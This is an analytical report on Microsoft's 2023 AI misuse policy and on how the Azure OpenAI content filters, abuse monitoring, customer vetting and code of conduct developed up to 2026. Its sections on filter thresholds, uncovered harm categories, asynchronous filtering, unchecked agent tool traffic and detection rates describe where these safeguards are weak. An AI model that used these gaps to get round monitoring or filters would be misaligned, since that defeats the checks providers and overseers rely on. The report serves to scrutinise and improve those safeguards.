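# Microsoft's 2023 policy on preventing and monitoring AI misuse, and how it held up

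## What Microsoft said in October 2023

On 27 October 2023, a few days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Microsoft published *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a 24-page document on how it tests, secures and monitors its AI products. One section of about 300 words covers misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system for harmful or illegal ends such as cyberattacks, disinformation or fraud. Most of that section is general. Microsoft named only one working system, the abuse monitoring in its Azure OpenAI service. The only figure is the storage period for customers' prompts, which a footnote gives as up to 30 days.

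Microsoft wrote the document because Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies for their safety policies in September 2023. Six companies published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's list of responses also includes a seventh, Inflection. The request covered nine areas: managing risk as models grow more capable, model evaluations and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its failures), information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labelling AI-generated material, safety research, misuse, and controls on training data. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published the same day as the six policies, describes these areas in detail.

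Six of the nine areas matched promises that Microsoft and other companies had made to the White House that July. The UK government added misuse and training data to these because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than the July promises. This may explain why misuse is missing from Microsoft's own announcement, the blog post *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023). In it, Microsoft listed progress on red teaming, security, labels for AI-generated images, research grants and work with other companies, and tied each item to a White House commitment.

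Azure OpenAI, now part of a platform called Microsoft Foundry, is Microsoft's cloud service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Its customers are mainly businesses and software developers that build models such as GPT-4 into products they design themselves. Microsoft built the whole Bing Chat application and dealt with its users directly, whereas the person typing into an Azure OpenAI application is usually a user of Microsoft's customer. The person responsible for misuse may therefore be the customer or a user with whom Microsoft has never dealt.

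### The misuse section, sentence by sentence

The section is nine sentences long, with a footnote. Microsoft began by describing an "iterative cycle of mapping, measuring, and managing risk" that its products go through before and after release. The three verbs come from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Roughly, mapping a risk means finding out what could go wrong, measuring it means estimating how often it happens and how well the safeguards work, and managing it means reducing it. Microsoft then wrote that it must apply its practices on evaluation, security and data repeatedly, "as appropriate", and referred readers in brackets to the sections on those practices for details. It ended the paragraph by saying that oversight matters as much after a launch as before one.

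This is a description of a management method, and an outsider probably couldn't learn anything about Azure OpenAI that would prove any of it false.

The next three sentences mostly state intentions. Microsoft wrote that when it learns of new patterns of misuse, from its own research, internal red teaming or outside reports, "we must be prepared to act to contain issues", improve products, add safeguards and protect customers. It said that it works with partners on better safeguards and "regularly" tests its incident response plans, adjusting them where necessary. It also said that it regularly reviews its policies on security controls and on what it tells customers. The last two sentences are worded as claims about current practice, but Microsoft did not identify the plans or report any test results. It also did not say how often it runs the tests, so "regularly" could mean every week or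 once a year.

Microsoft discussed particular systems only at the end. It wrote that its AI products have "built-in or add-on" features that monitor for patterns of misuse after release, and that product teams learn from the findings. Its example was Azure OpenAI's abuse monitoring, which "detects and mitigates" recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of the code of conduct, the contract terms on what customers may not do with the service.

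This fairly narrow claim describes a system in operation. "Recurring" means that abuse monitoring looks for a pattern across requests rather than a single bad one. "Mitigates" could mean anything from sending a warning email to closing an account, and Microsoft did not specify. Nor did it disclose how many customers the system had caught, how often it was wrong, or how much abuse had to accumulate before anyone acted. The main text of Microsoft's section contains no numbers, deadlines or thresholds.

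### The footnote

The checkable facts are in footnote 68, where Microsoft stated that Azure OpenAI stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect and mitigate abuse. A customer could turn off abuse monitoring if it met Microsoft's criteria for limited access (a rule that a customer must register and be approved before using a service or setting) and attested that it would restrict its use to specific purposes. Microsoft now calls such an exception modified abuse monitoring.

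Anyone can check these statements against the technical documentation and the contract terms, which isn't possible with a phrase like "as appropriate". They also matter for judging whether the monitoring could work, because a system that looks for recurring behaviour needs some record of earlier activity. For an approved customer who had switched the monitoring off, Microsoft would have had to rely on its judgement at the time of approval, the customer's word, and any safeguards that act on one request at a time. The footnote doesn't include the number of customers with the exception or their share of the service's traffic, so the exception might have covered a handful of hospitals and banks or much of the business.

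The main safeguard that acts on single requests is the content filter, a set of classifier models that score prompts and outputs for harm and block those above a set severity. Microsoft described it 13 pages before the misuse section, under model evaluations and red teaming, as an example of a safeguard whose effect the company measures. A reader who skipped the misuse section's bracketed pointer to other sections could therefore miss it. Microsoft wrote that it builds content filtering in across Azure OpenAI. It said it had also turned on a similar system by default for Llama 2, a Meta model that it hosts, to reduce both intentional misuse and mistakes by the model. Microsoft did not state in either section how severe a prompt had to be before the filter blocked it, or what share of harmful prompts got through.

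### Beside the UK government's six practices

The UK government's paper contains 42 practices across the nine areas, six of them on misuse. The government presented them as emerging ideas for companies to choose from, not as requirements. It wrote the misuse section with cloud services like Azure OpenAI in mind, where the provider keeps the model on its own machines and can see how people use it. An omission from Microsoft's policy is not necessarily a refusal, because the companies published on the same day as the paper and Microsoft had been asked about the nine areas, not the 42 practices. Still, the six misuse practices are the closest thing to a standard from that time, and Microsoft's answers to them were uneven.

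| UK practice | What Microsoft wrote | Where in its document |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and monitor patterns of misuse | Addressed: abuse monitoring, with prompts and outputs stored for up to 30 days | Misuse section and footnote |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Addressed: content filters across Azure OpenAI | Model evaluations and red teaming |
| Use other safeguards against harmful outputs, such as fine-tuning and standing instructions to the model | In part: standing instructions in Bing Chat, nothing specific to Azure OpenAI | Model evaluations and red teaming |
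| Restrict users who behave suspiciously, with identity checks | Barely: approval and an attestation before a customer can switch monitoring off | Footnote to the misuse section |
| Prepare for worst-case misuse, including rapid withdrawal of a model | In general terms: incident plans and "rapid containment", nothing on withdrawing a model | Misuse section; security controls |
| Keep assessing whether safeguards work and what they cost users | In part: measurement of safeguards and regular policy reviews, with no results | Model evaluations and red teaming; misuse section |

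Microsoft was most concrete about monitoring, but the UK paper goes further in two respects. First, the government suggested that companies publicly report broad patterns of misuse, such as the rate at which filters block harmful inputs or the number of users banned. Microsoft gave no such figures, though it promised an annual transparency report on responsible AI, with an account of its governance and some case studies. Second, the government thought investigators might need logs from "several months prior" in severe cases. It also warned that keeping logs for long can harm privacy, and it set no figure of its own, so the 30-day limit is a defensible compromise. But under that limit, an investigator who learned of an abuse campaign six weeks after it began would find the first prompts gone.

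The gap is wider on measures for individual users. The UK government listed warnings, rate limits, stricter filters and bans for users who repeatedly trip a filter, and a right of appeal for those who think a restriction is mistaken. It also proposed "know your customer" checks, stricter for more dangerous models or high volumes of use, because a banned user can otherwise open a new account. It suggested reserving looser filters and similar privileges for verified users in established organisations, and Microsoft's footnote fits that idea reasonably well. Microsoft's document doesn't mention bans, appeals or identity checks. Microsoft did have registration rules for Azure OpenAI at the time, and the footnote links to them, but it did not present them as a defence against misuse.

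In the worst cases, the UK government wanted companies to be able to return quickly to an earlier version of a model or withdraw it altogether. It wanted them to decide beforehand who could approve this, which kinds of misuse would justify it and how fast it would happen, and to hold practice runs. Microsoft's regular tests of its incident plans sound something like practice runs. But the plans it described are for containing "issues", and under security it promised "rapid containment" of AI vulnerabilities, which is a different problem from someone misusing a model that has no vulnerability. Withdrawing a model from Azure OpenAI would break the products that customers had built on it. The UK government recommended warning users of this in advance, and Microsoft's document contains no such warning.

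Some of the missing details may have been OpenAI's to describe, not Microsoft's. OpenAI trained GPT-4, so fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests was largely OpenAI's work, and Microsoft asked readers to take the two companies' responses together. In its response, OpenAI warned of increasingly severe risks from misuse as models improve, and announced a team called Preparedness to track them, including risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But decisions about an Azure customer's account were Microsoft's, because it held the contract and the stored prompts and could cut off service.

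### How outside reviewers judged it

Within days, a group led from the University of Cambridge had compared the companies' documents with the 42 practices on the UK list. *AI safety policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, reports the scores of 15 assessors, including specialists in AI regulation, alignment and forecasting. A company got 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not, and at least two people checked every score. Microsoft scored 63 of a possible 84 points (75%), level with Google DeepMind, just ahead of OpenAI (74%) and behind Anthropic (82%). Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%) were well below. Microsoft lost most of its points on managing risk as models grow more capable, where it had mainly referred readers to a policy that OpenAI had not finished.

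The 75% score covers all nine areas, not just misuse. The finding that no company met the practice on worst-case misuse and the withdrawal of models is more relevant, and it agrees with a plain reading of Microsoft's text.

The assessors scored published documents, not conduct. They did not test Azure OpenAI with harmful prompts or check whether Microsoft closed abusive accounts. An excellent but unpublished withdrawal plan would have scored zero, while vague but promising language could earn half marks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and invited criticism. They also treated the 42 practices as a standard companies should meet, though the government had not claimed that much for them.

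Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the danger of human extinction from AI, was much harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he wrote that none of the policies was close to adequate and that he would give every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He ranked Microsoft below Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind and above Amazon and Meta. Soares based his grades on his own view of the risk rather than on the UK list. He believes that any progress towards AI smarter than humans carries an unacceptable risk, and he wanted development to stop. He considered monitoring for misuse "nice to have" but doubtful as a defence against extinction. His F is therefore a judgement on AI development as a whole, and is of little use in assessing whether Microsoft could catch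 a fraudster using Azure OpenAI.

Soares had only skimmed the documents. His colleague Matthew Gray read them more closely and judged that Microsoft was focused on short-term security risks. As evidence, Gray wrote that Microsoft never brings up biological risks. This is not quite right, because Microsoft listed biosecurity among the topics for outside experts to test before it released any highly capable model of its own. But that is the only mention, and it is outside the misuse section, so the error does not undermine Gray's broader impression. Gray also complained that such documents contained little to evaluate, and thought a meaningful judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records.

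*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later and more systematic study, broke the July 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Microsoft satisfied 22 of the 30, or 73.3%, the fourth-best result, against an average of 53%. The study has no indicator for the monitoring of misuse, because the commitments did not cover it, so it does not fill that gap.

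A few of the indicators are related to misuse. Microsoft got credit for internal red teaming, which had to cover misuse, and for sharing information on risks with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It got no credit for sharing such information with governments or for empowering its trust and safety team, the kind of team that would handle abuse. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but they found no evidence that the trust and safety team had the resources and authority it needed. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed Phi-4, which Microsoft had trained itself, rather than the OpenAI models that Azure OpenAI customers mostly came for. For six of Microsoft's 22 points, on security, bug bounties and the labelling of AI-generated content, the evidence they cite is Microsoft's own October 2023 document.

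## How the filters and abuse monitoring work, and how they changed

Microsoft's 2023 policy did not specify how harmful a prompt had to be before the content filter blocked it, or what happened to a customer whose pattern of use looked abusive. Microsoft's technical documentation for developers covers both. Because the documentation is the company's own account, it shows how the system should work but provides little evidence of how well it works. It is still better evidence than the policy, because customers write software that relies on the documentation and would notice if, for example, the service did not return the errors Microsoft describes.

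### What the content filter scores

The filter's classifiers rate the severity of each prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high for each of four kinds of harm: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. Microsoft publishes definitions of these levels with examples. Under violence, a bloody scene in a novel counts as low, a request for instructions on attacking someone as medium, and a plan for a bombing as high.

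In May 2024, the default setting blocked content rated medium or high severity and allowed anything milder, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. In June 2026, Microsoft still listed medium as the default threshold for text models, for both prompts and answers.

Suppose someone using a customer's chatbot asks how to injure a neighbour, and the classifiers score the prompt as medium for violence. Under the default setting, the customer's program receives an error message instead of an answer. If the customer has changed the threshold for prompts to high, the same prompt reaches the model. The model may refuse, because OpenAI trains its models to decline such requests. If it answers, the filter scores the answer separately. Instructions for hurting someone are also medium under Microsoft's definitions, so the filter blocks the answer unless the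 customer has loosened the threshold for answers too.

| Filter setting | What happens to a prompt scored medium | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Block low, medium and high | Blocked | Any customer |
| Block medium and high (default) | Blocked | Any customer |
| Block high only | Reaches the model | Any customer |
| Label only | Reaches the model; the response carries the score | Approved customers |
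| Off | Reaches the model | Approved customers |

Some customers have legitimate reasons to loosen the filter. Microsoft's medium level for violence also includes references to known mass shootings and the Holocaust that don't endorse them, and a news archive or history course could hardly avoid such references.

A bigger limitation is that none of the four categories covers fraud, malware or disinformation. A polite phishing email contains no hatred, sex, violence or self-harm, so the severity filters probably wouldn't block it. Microsoft has other classifiers, including one for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its own rules) and one for copyrighted text, but a fraudster who asks for a convincing letter from a bank may not trigger those either. Azure OpenAI depends mostly on abuse monitoring and the model's refusals to counter such misuse.

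Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages. Microsoft also designed the service to let requests through unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow. The response then includes an error message that the customer's program can check for. Microsoft doesn't state how often this happens.

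### Looser settings and a stronger default

On 15 November 2023, less than three weeks after publishing its policy, Microsoft began letting every customer set the filter to block only high-severity content. Until then, customers without special approval could make the filter stricter than the default but not looser (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Turning the filter off still required approval. Microsoft still built content filtering in across Azure OpenAI, as its policy stated, but customers now had more control over how much the filter blocked.

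Microsoft introduced jailbreak detection in the same announcement, as an optional preview feature. Customers had to switch it on themselves until July 2024, when Microsoft released a new default called DefaultV2. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, this default blocks jailbreak attempts and known text such as song lyrics, and labels code that matches public sources. It was an improvement for customers who never open the settings, but Microsoft applied it only to new deployments (a deployment is a customer's own running copy of a model). A chatbot set up that spring would have kept its old settings, without jailbreak detection unless the customer had added it. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* shows that, as of February 2025, any customer could switch jailbreak detection off.

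The option to run the filter asynchronously trades some safety for speed. Many applications show an answer as the model writes it, but the service normally holds back each stretch of text until the filter has checked it, so the answer appears in bursts. In asynchronous mode, the service releases the text at once and the filter checks it afterwards, so a user may see harmful passages before the filter reacts. Zarfati gave this risk as the reason for limiting the option to approved, trusted customers. Six months later, in May 2024, Microsoft opened it to everyone and mentioned only the gain in speed in its release note. An application can remove a harmful passage from the screen after the filter flags it, which may be enough when the model has made a mistake. This is less useful against deliberate misuse, because the user may already have copied the text.

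In March 2025 Microsoft let customers choose a filter configuration for each request, and in October 2025 it added a filter for personal information in the model's output.

By June 2026 Microsoft had renamed the filters Guardrails and extended them, in preview, to agents, programs in which a model acts through tools such as a search engine or a database. Guardrails can check what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. But an agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the customer sets violence detection only for an agent's prompts and final answers, so the traffic between the agent and its tools goes unchecked.

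More settings also give customers more ways to make mistakes, and Microsoft's guidance isn't always reliable. Its overview of Guardrails labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive". This is backwards, because a low threshold catches everything from low severity upwards. A customer who trusted the labels could choose the high threshold to tighten the filter and end up loosening it.

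Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about the default threshold for image models. In October 2024, *Default content safety policies* listed the stricter low threshold for the image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. In June 2026, Microsoft listed medium for image generation on one page but still gave low as the default for image models on another. Microsoft may have loosened the default for newer models, or one of the pages may be out of date.

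### From a flagged prompt to a suspended account

Microsoft describes abuse monitoring in stages, beginning with classifiers that give prompts and answers severity scores like the filter's.

Next, algorithms look for patterns in the customer's use and score them based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it seems intentional. Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of apparent intent. The single question about injuring a neighbour would probably add little to the score, whereas hundreds of similar questions mixed with jailbreak attempts should produce a high one. Microsoft doesn't publish the score at which it acts. This secrecy is reasonable, since abusers could use a published threshold to work out how much they could get away with, but without it outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

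An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged prompts and answers. If the model's confidence is too low in a complicated case, or if the automated review is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may review the material instead. The employee needs a manager's approval for access and must use a secured workstation. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

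If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the service if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. The vague word "mitigates" in the 2023 policy therefore covers both warnings and account closures.

The email goes to the customer, who may be running an honest business with one abusive user. In March 2024 Microsoft added a dashboard to help customers find abusive users. According to Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*, the dashboard relies on user information that customers send with their requests. Customers are probably less likely to send it if they have little interest in policing their users.

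AI review dates from 18 November 2024, according to the change log on Microsoft's privacy page. In an older description, Microsoft mentioned only its employees as reviewers and listed frequency and severity, but not intent, as examples of what the system considered. An AI model can read far more prompts than a team of employees could, so the change may well have widened the monitoring. In its documentation, Microsoft doesn't report how often the AI reviewer is wrong or how often employees overrule it.

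Microsoft rewrote the privacy page on 3 October 2025. It extended the page to other models that it sells directly through Foundry, put the filters and abuse monitoring in separate sections, and clarified what it does about severe or recurring abuse. Microsoft has also slightly widened what its employees may read. In December 2024, they could read only material that the monitoring system had already flagged, but by May 2026 they could also read prompts and answers that formed part of a potentially abusive pattern.

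The more important change concerns modified abuse monitoring, the exception for approved customers with sensitive data. In the September 2024 version of *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft promised not to store these customers' prompts or answers, which it said made human review impossible. That version did not mention review by AI. By December 2024, Microsoft had added that an AI model might still review the prompts and answers as the service handled them. Under the May 2026 version, if automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, and may ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits.

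This is stricter than the arrangement in the 2023 footnote. The exception now exempts approved customers from storage and human review, but not necessarily from detection. Some of the gap remains, because Microsoft says only that it "may" run detection for these customers, and warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

### What happened to the 30 days

Microsoft had stated the 30-day storage period before the 2023 footnote. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) quoted the same statement from Microsoft's documentation that June, and the statement was still on Microsoft's privacy page in the September 2024 version.

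It was gone from the version of 17 December 2024. Microsoft did not record the removal in the change log, but the only other update in between was in November, when it introduced AI review, so it probably made both changes at the same time.

A customer soon noticed and, on 22 February 2025, asked on Microsoft's support forum whether the 30-day policy still applied, requesting a link to confirm it (Simon, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Two days later, a Microsoft employee who moderates the forum replied that the service did retain prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. The moderator referred Simon to Microsoft's general data protection contract, not to a page stating the 30-day figure.

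That same week, *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on Microsoft's own blog, had said that the service might capture a sample of a customer's prompts and answers if its algorithms flagged possible violations. That is much less than keeping every prompt for a month.

The confusion lasted into 2026. In January, Lesson (2026) asked in *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* how to stop Microsoft from keeping sensitive property documents. Another forum moderator working for Microsoft answered that the company kept prompts for up to 30 days by default, and called this "standard and documented". The May 2026 version of Microsoft's privacy page gives no storage period for abuse monitoring.

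Microsoft may have stopped storing everything once an AI model could review prompts as they arrived. The current page fits this explanation fairly well, since Microsoft says there that automated review doesn't store prompts and mentions a data store only for human review. Alternatively, Microsoft may still keep everything for up to 30 days and have removed that figure from the page. The moderators' answers support this, though they could have been repeating an old policy. The page seems more reliable than the moderators' answers, but Microsoft hasn't said which explanation is correct.

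If Microsoft now keeps only flagged samples, an investigator would have much less to read than in 2023, and nothing from an abuser the system failed to flag. But storing less would also give more privacy to the many customers who do nothing wrong.

### How accurate the systems are

Microsoft's descriptions of the filter and abuse monitoring contain no error rates. The most relevant outside test of the filter is *RealHarm* (2025), which ran moderation systems on conversations that had gone wrong in real AI applications. The systems included Azure AI Content Safety, the Microsoft service that powers the Azure OpenAI filter. It and two other commercial services, from OpenAI and Google, raised few false alarms but caught only 10–50% of the unsafe conversations. Several specialised guardrail systems did only moderately well at catching them and raised many more false alarms.

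The result is poor, but it doesn't give a miss rate for Azure OpenAI. The range covers three companies' services, and Microsoft's could be at either end. The conversations may also be harder than average, since they come from cases where an application had already failed. The researchers also tested the moderation services alone, without a model that could refuse or a system that monitors for repeated abuse. Still, a customer who relied on the filter alone should expect it to miss a lot.

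Two studies of hate speech used an older Microsoft moderation service, so they are weaker evidence about the current filter. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries from four datasets to five companies' services. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, which insults a group through stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs. They also wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hatred or reclaiming a slur. The services often treated words for a group's identity, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech, which helps to explain both errors. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), a similar comparison with preliminary results, found that Microsoft's service often missed hate speech.

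*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* provides a small measurement of false alarms in Azure OpenAI. Researchers used GPT-4 to search 200 emergency department notes for signs that a patient had been in prison. The content filter blocked three notes (1.5%), which the researchers left out of the analysis. With so few notes, the true rate for similar records could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 4%. Most businesses would probably see fewer false alarms, because emergency notes often describe violence and self-harm. But a hospital that lost even 1% of its records this way would have a good reason to ask for a looser filter.

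Abuse monitoring is much harder to measure from outside. A researcher would have to abuse the service persistently, in breach of the contract, and wait to see whether Microsoft reacted. Microsoft's documentation doesn't report how many customers the system flags, how many lose access or how many of those are innocent.

Occasional customer complaints confirm that the system acts on suspected abuse. Le (2026), a customer using free startup credits, complained on Microsoft's forum in May 2026 of being unable to deploy any model for several days after a warning about suspicious activity. A moderator replied that the platform's abuse detection had temporarily blocked Le's resource. The exchange doesn't show whether Le had done anything wrong. Even a complete list of such blocks wouldn't show what share of abuse Microsoft catches, because it would leave out the abusers the system missed.

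## How the access rules and the customer code changed

Filters and monitoring act only once a customer starts sending prompts. Microsoft can also refuse a customer beforehand, and until the summer of 2024 it vetted everyone who wanted to use Azure OpenAI.

As of 16 July 2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* limited the service to "approved enterprise customers and partners". Applicants had to fill in a form, pass vetting and attest to every use they planned, choosing from a list that varied by model. A company approved to summarise documents had to submit another form before building, say, a customer-service chatbot. Microsoft could ask customers to verify their information again. It kept sole discretion over whom to accept and did not spell out its criteria.

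This rule probably ended between 21 July and 24 September 2024. In *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working*, Shitrit (2024) complained on Microsoft's support forum on 20 July that the form had closed. A Microsoft employee replied the next day that the form should work and posted a link for applications. On 24 September, another customer in the same thread quoted new wording from Microsoft's documentation, "all Azure customers are eligible for access to Azure OpenAI models", and asked whether this meant no form was needed.

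Microsoft seems to have made the change quietly. Its release log for July to October 2024 lists new models, new regions and a stronger default filter, but not the end of general registration. In February 2025, one customer was still asking whether the form had gone, and a volunteer moderator confirmed that it had (Efff dd, 2025, *OpenAI per Subscription*).

Presumably, vetting every customer and every use took too much staff time as demand grew. Microsoft may also have come to trust its monitoring more. But it introduced AI review of flagged prompts only that November, at least about eight weeks after it had stopped vetting most new customers. If Microsoft meant the AI review to replace vetting, there was a gap between the two.

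Ending registration removed one of the few safeguards that applied before a customer's first prompt. Microsoft had never presented registration as a defence against misuse in its 2023 policy, so the change did not break a promise made there.

### Models and settings that still need approval

Under the later rule, as it stood in June 2026, Microsoft permits any use that is consistent with its contract terms and code of conduct. Customers must register only if they want a model marked limited access, or if they want to switch off the filters or change abuse monitoring. Microsoft lists the following models with a registration requirement in its release log:

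| Released on Azure | Model | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Registration; at first only in a trial area |
| December 2024 | o1 | Registration; earlier approved customers joined a waiting list automatically |
| March 2025 | computer-use-preview | Separate application, even for customers approved for other models |
| April 2025 | gpt-image-1 | Registration |
| August 2025 | gpt-5 | Registration, but not for gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano or gpt-5-chat |
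| September 2025 | gpt-5-codex | Registration; automatic for customers approved for models such as gpt-5 |
| October 2025 | gpt-image-1-mini | Registration |
| December 2025 | gpt-image-1.5 | Registration |

Most of these models were unusually good at reasoning, programming or making images when they came out, and computer-use-preview powers a feature for operating a computer, so it makes sense to look for serious misuse there. But Microsoft doesn't explain in the log how it chose them, and safety may not have been the only reason. The waiting list for o1 suggests Microsoft was also rationing a model it couldn't yet supply to everyone.

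The check is also looser than the old one. A customer approved for gpt-5 received access to gpt-5-codex, a model specialised for programming, without applying again. This approval is closer to clearing a trusted customer than to reviewing how the customer plans to use each model.

Limited access still existed in late 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*, a log of edits to its contract terms up to 15 November 2026, records additions to the scheme but no end to it. In April, Microsoft added "Guardrails for High-Risk Content" for models it sells directly. Microsoft gives only the name, but the entry probably means that customers need approval to change the filters for the most dangerous material. In August, it added a service called Web IQ. The log doesn't list individual models, so it doesn't show whether gpt-5-codex, for instance, still required registration in November.

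The rules on exceptions have changed less. In July 2024, only managed customers (those with their own Microsoft account team) and partners working with such teams could apply to turn off the filters or to have modified abuse monitoring, which exempts them from prompt storage and human review. By June 2026, Microsoft had also opened applications to customers in "an eligible program", without naming any on the page. It warned that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. Microsoft had already applied stricter rules in August 2024, when it offered a new version of GPT-4o in a trial area. It kept abuse monitoring on there even for customers with an approved exception, and let nobody change the default filters.

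Managed status is a convenient test because an account team presumably knows who the customer is and what its business does, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular request is reasonable. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) gives the example of Bell's start-up, which processes sensitive data. The company had already loosened the filter as far as an ordinary customer can, but the filter still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after the company had removed anything open to misreading. When the company applied for an exception in spring 2026, Microsoft refused, gave the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status at the time.

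This is one customer's account, and Microsoft might have refused a full application on other grounds. But the stated reason was the type of account rather than the risk. A large company with an account team could at least apply, while the start-up could not qualify even by showing that its use was safe.

### Whether to vet everyone

Ordinary fraud doesn't require an advanced model. Someone who wants convincing phishing emails could use gpt-5-chat, which needed no registration. Vetting every customer might stop such a person at the start. Vetting would also make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, which is why the UK government argued for identity checks.

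The old list of declared uses could also have helped detect misuse. Suppose a company registers to summarise contracts and then generates thousands of letters in the name of a bank. No single letter may look harmful, but the mismatch with the declared use is suspicious. Microsoft may never have checked for such mismatches, though, as the signs of abuse it describes in its documentation don't include them.

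But a dishonest applicant can lie on the form. Vetting covers Microsoft's customer but not the customer's users, and it doesn't stop a thief who steals an approved customer's API key (the secret string that lets a program use the account). The old rule also shut out everyone who wasn't an enterprise or a partner, including individuals. It made honest companies wait, and presumably had reviewers reading many applications for harmless chatbots. Their time is better spent on the few models that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

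Selective vetting is therefore a reasonable defence against the rarest and most serious misuse, but a weak one against fraud, which often needs only a cheap model. Microsoft could have kept part of the benefit by checking who its customers were without approving each use. It is hard to know how much of the benefit it lost, because the rules don't give the number of applicants it had rejected or the reasons.

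### The code of conduct, old and new

Now that most customers no longer have to register, Microsoft relies more on its code of conduct. The available copy of the older version, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, dates from November 2024. The text must be older, or at least have been out of date by then, because it still limits the service to approved enterprise customers.

Microsoft later had a code for all its generative AI services, which it merged with its facial recognition and synthetic speech codes on 26 February 2025 to create the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Version 2.0 followed on 1 April 2025. Most of the differences between the Azure OpenAI code and version 2.0 could therefore have first appeared in the generative AI code. Microsoft's document history gives a clear date only for the rules on autonomous systems, which Microsoft added in version 2.0.

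| Subject | Azure OpenAI code | Enterprise code, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses | Customers may not go beyond the uses they registered | No such limit |
| Chatbots | No erotic, romantic or companionship chatbots | No erotic or romantic chatbots |
| Facial recognition for US police | Banned | Banned for state and local police |
| Detecting fraudulent users | Required "as appropriate" | Required for all applications |
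| Disclosing that output comes from AI | Not among the listed duties | Required |
| Securing access to the service | Not among the listed duties | Required, including strong user authentication |
| Autonomous systems | No specific rules | People must be able to monitor the system and intervene |

The rule limiting customers to their declared uses made little sense once most customers no longer declared any. The change on companionship is more substantive, since a company may now build a chatbot that acts as a friend, provided it isn't erotic or romantic. Microsoft also dropped a ban on chatbots that claim special wisdom or knowledge without being clearly labeled as entertainment. The code still gives vulnerable users some protection. For example, a companion app would break it by exploiting a child's age in a way likely to cause significant harm.

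Microsoft kept the ban on facial recognition for US police but changed the wording slightly. The old clause covered "a police department in the United States", while the new one specifies state or local departments, which seems to leave out federal agencies. This may be a clarification, because the old code already used the phrase "state or local police" elsewhere. The worldwide ban on real-time facial recognition with police officers' mobile cameras is unchanged.

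The general rule against identifying people by their faces or voices also changed, though less visibly. The old code exempted certain media, entertainment and accessibility uses. The new one instead exempts customers approved to modify the content filter or abuse monitoring, so a single approval can now loosen both the technical safeguards and the contract.

The stronger duty to detect fraudulent users probably matters most for misuse. The old code prefaced every duty to build safeguards with "as appropriate for the application and circumstances", which gave customers plenty of room to decide that a measure didn't apply to them. The new code requires customers to ensure that all their applications have measures to detect fraud, both when someone opens an account and during use. They must also have strong controls on inputs and outputs.

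Microsoft no longer vets most of its customers but requires every customer to watch for fraudulent users. This makes some sense because the customer is closer to those users. But Microsoft sets no standard for what counts as an adequate measure, and the code doesn't provide for any check before an application goes live. A careless customer might learn that its measures were inadequate only after someone had abused its application. Microsoft may then end the customer's access at its sole discretion.

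Customers must also secure access to their Microsoft AI services by protecting permissions and using strong user authentication, which should make it harder for an outsider to take over an account. Microsoft doesn't mention this requirement in the document history, so it could date from the intermediate code or from the merger in February 2025.

The rules on autonomous systems cover software that makes decisions and acts with little or no human involvement. Customers must give people adequate means to monitor such a system, notice anomalies and intervene, especially before a sensitive or irreversible action. They must also have controls to warn of failures and correct them, and must document what the system can do and how it reaches decisions. An agent that pays invoices, for example, would need a way for an employee to stop a suspicious payment.

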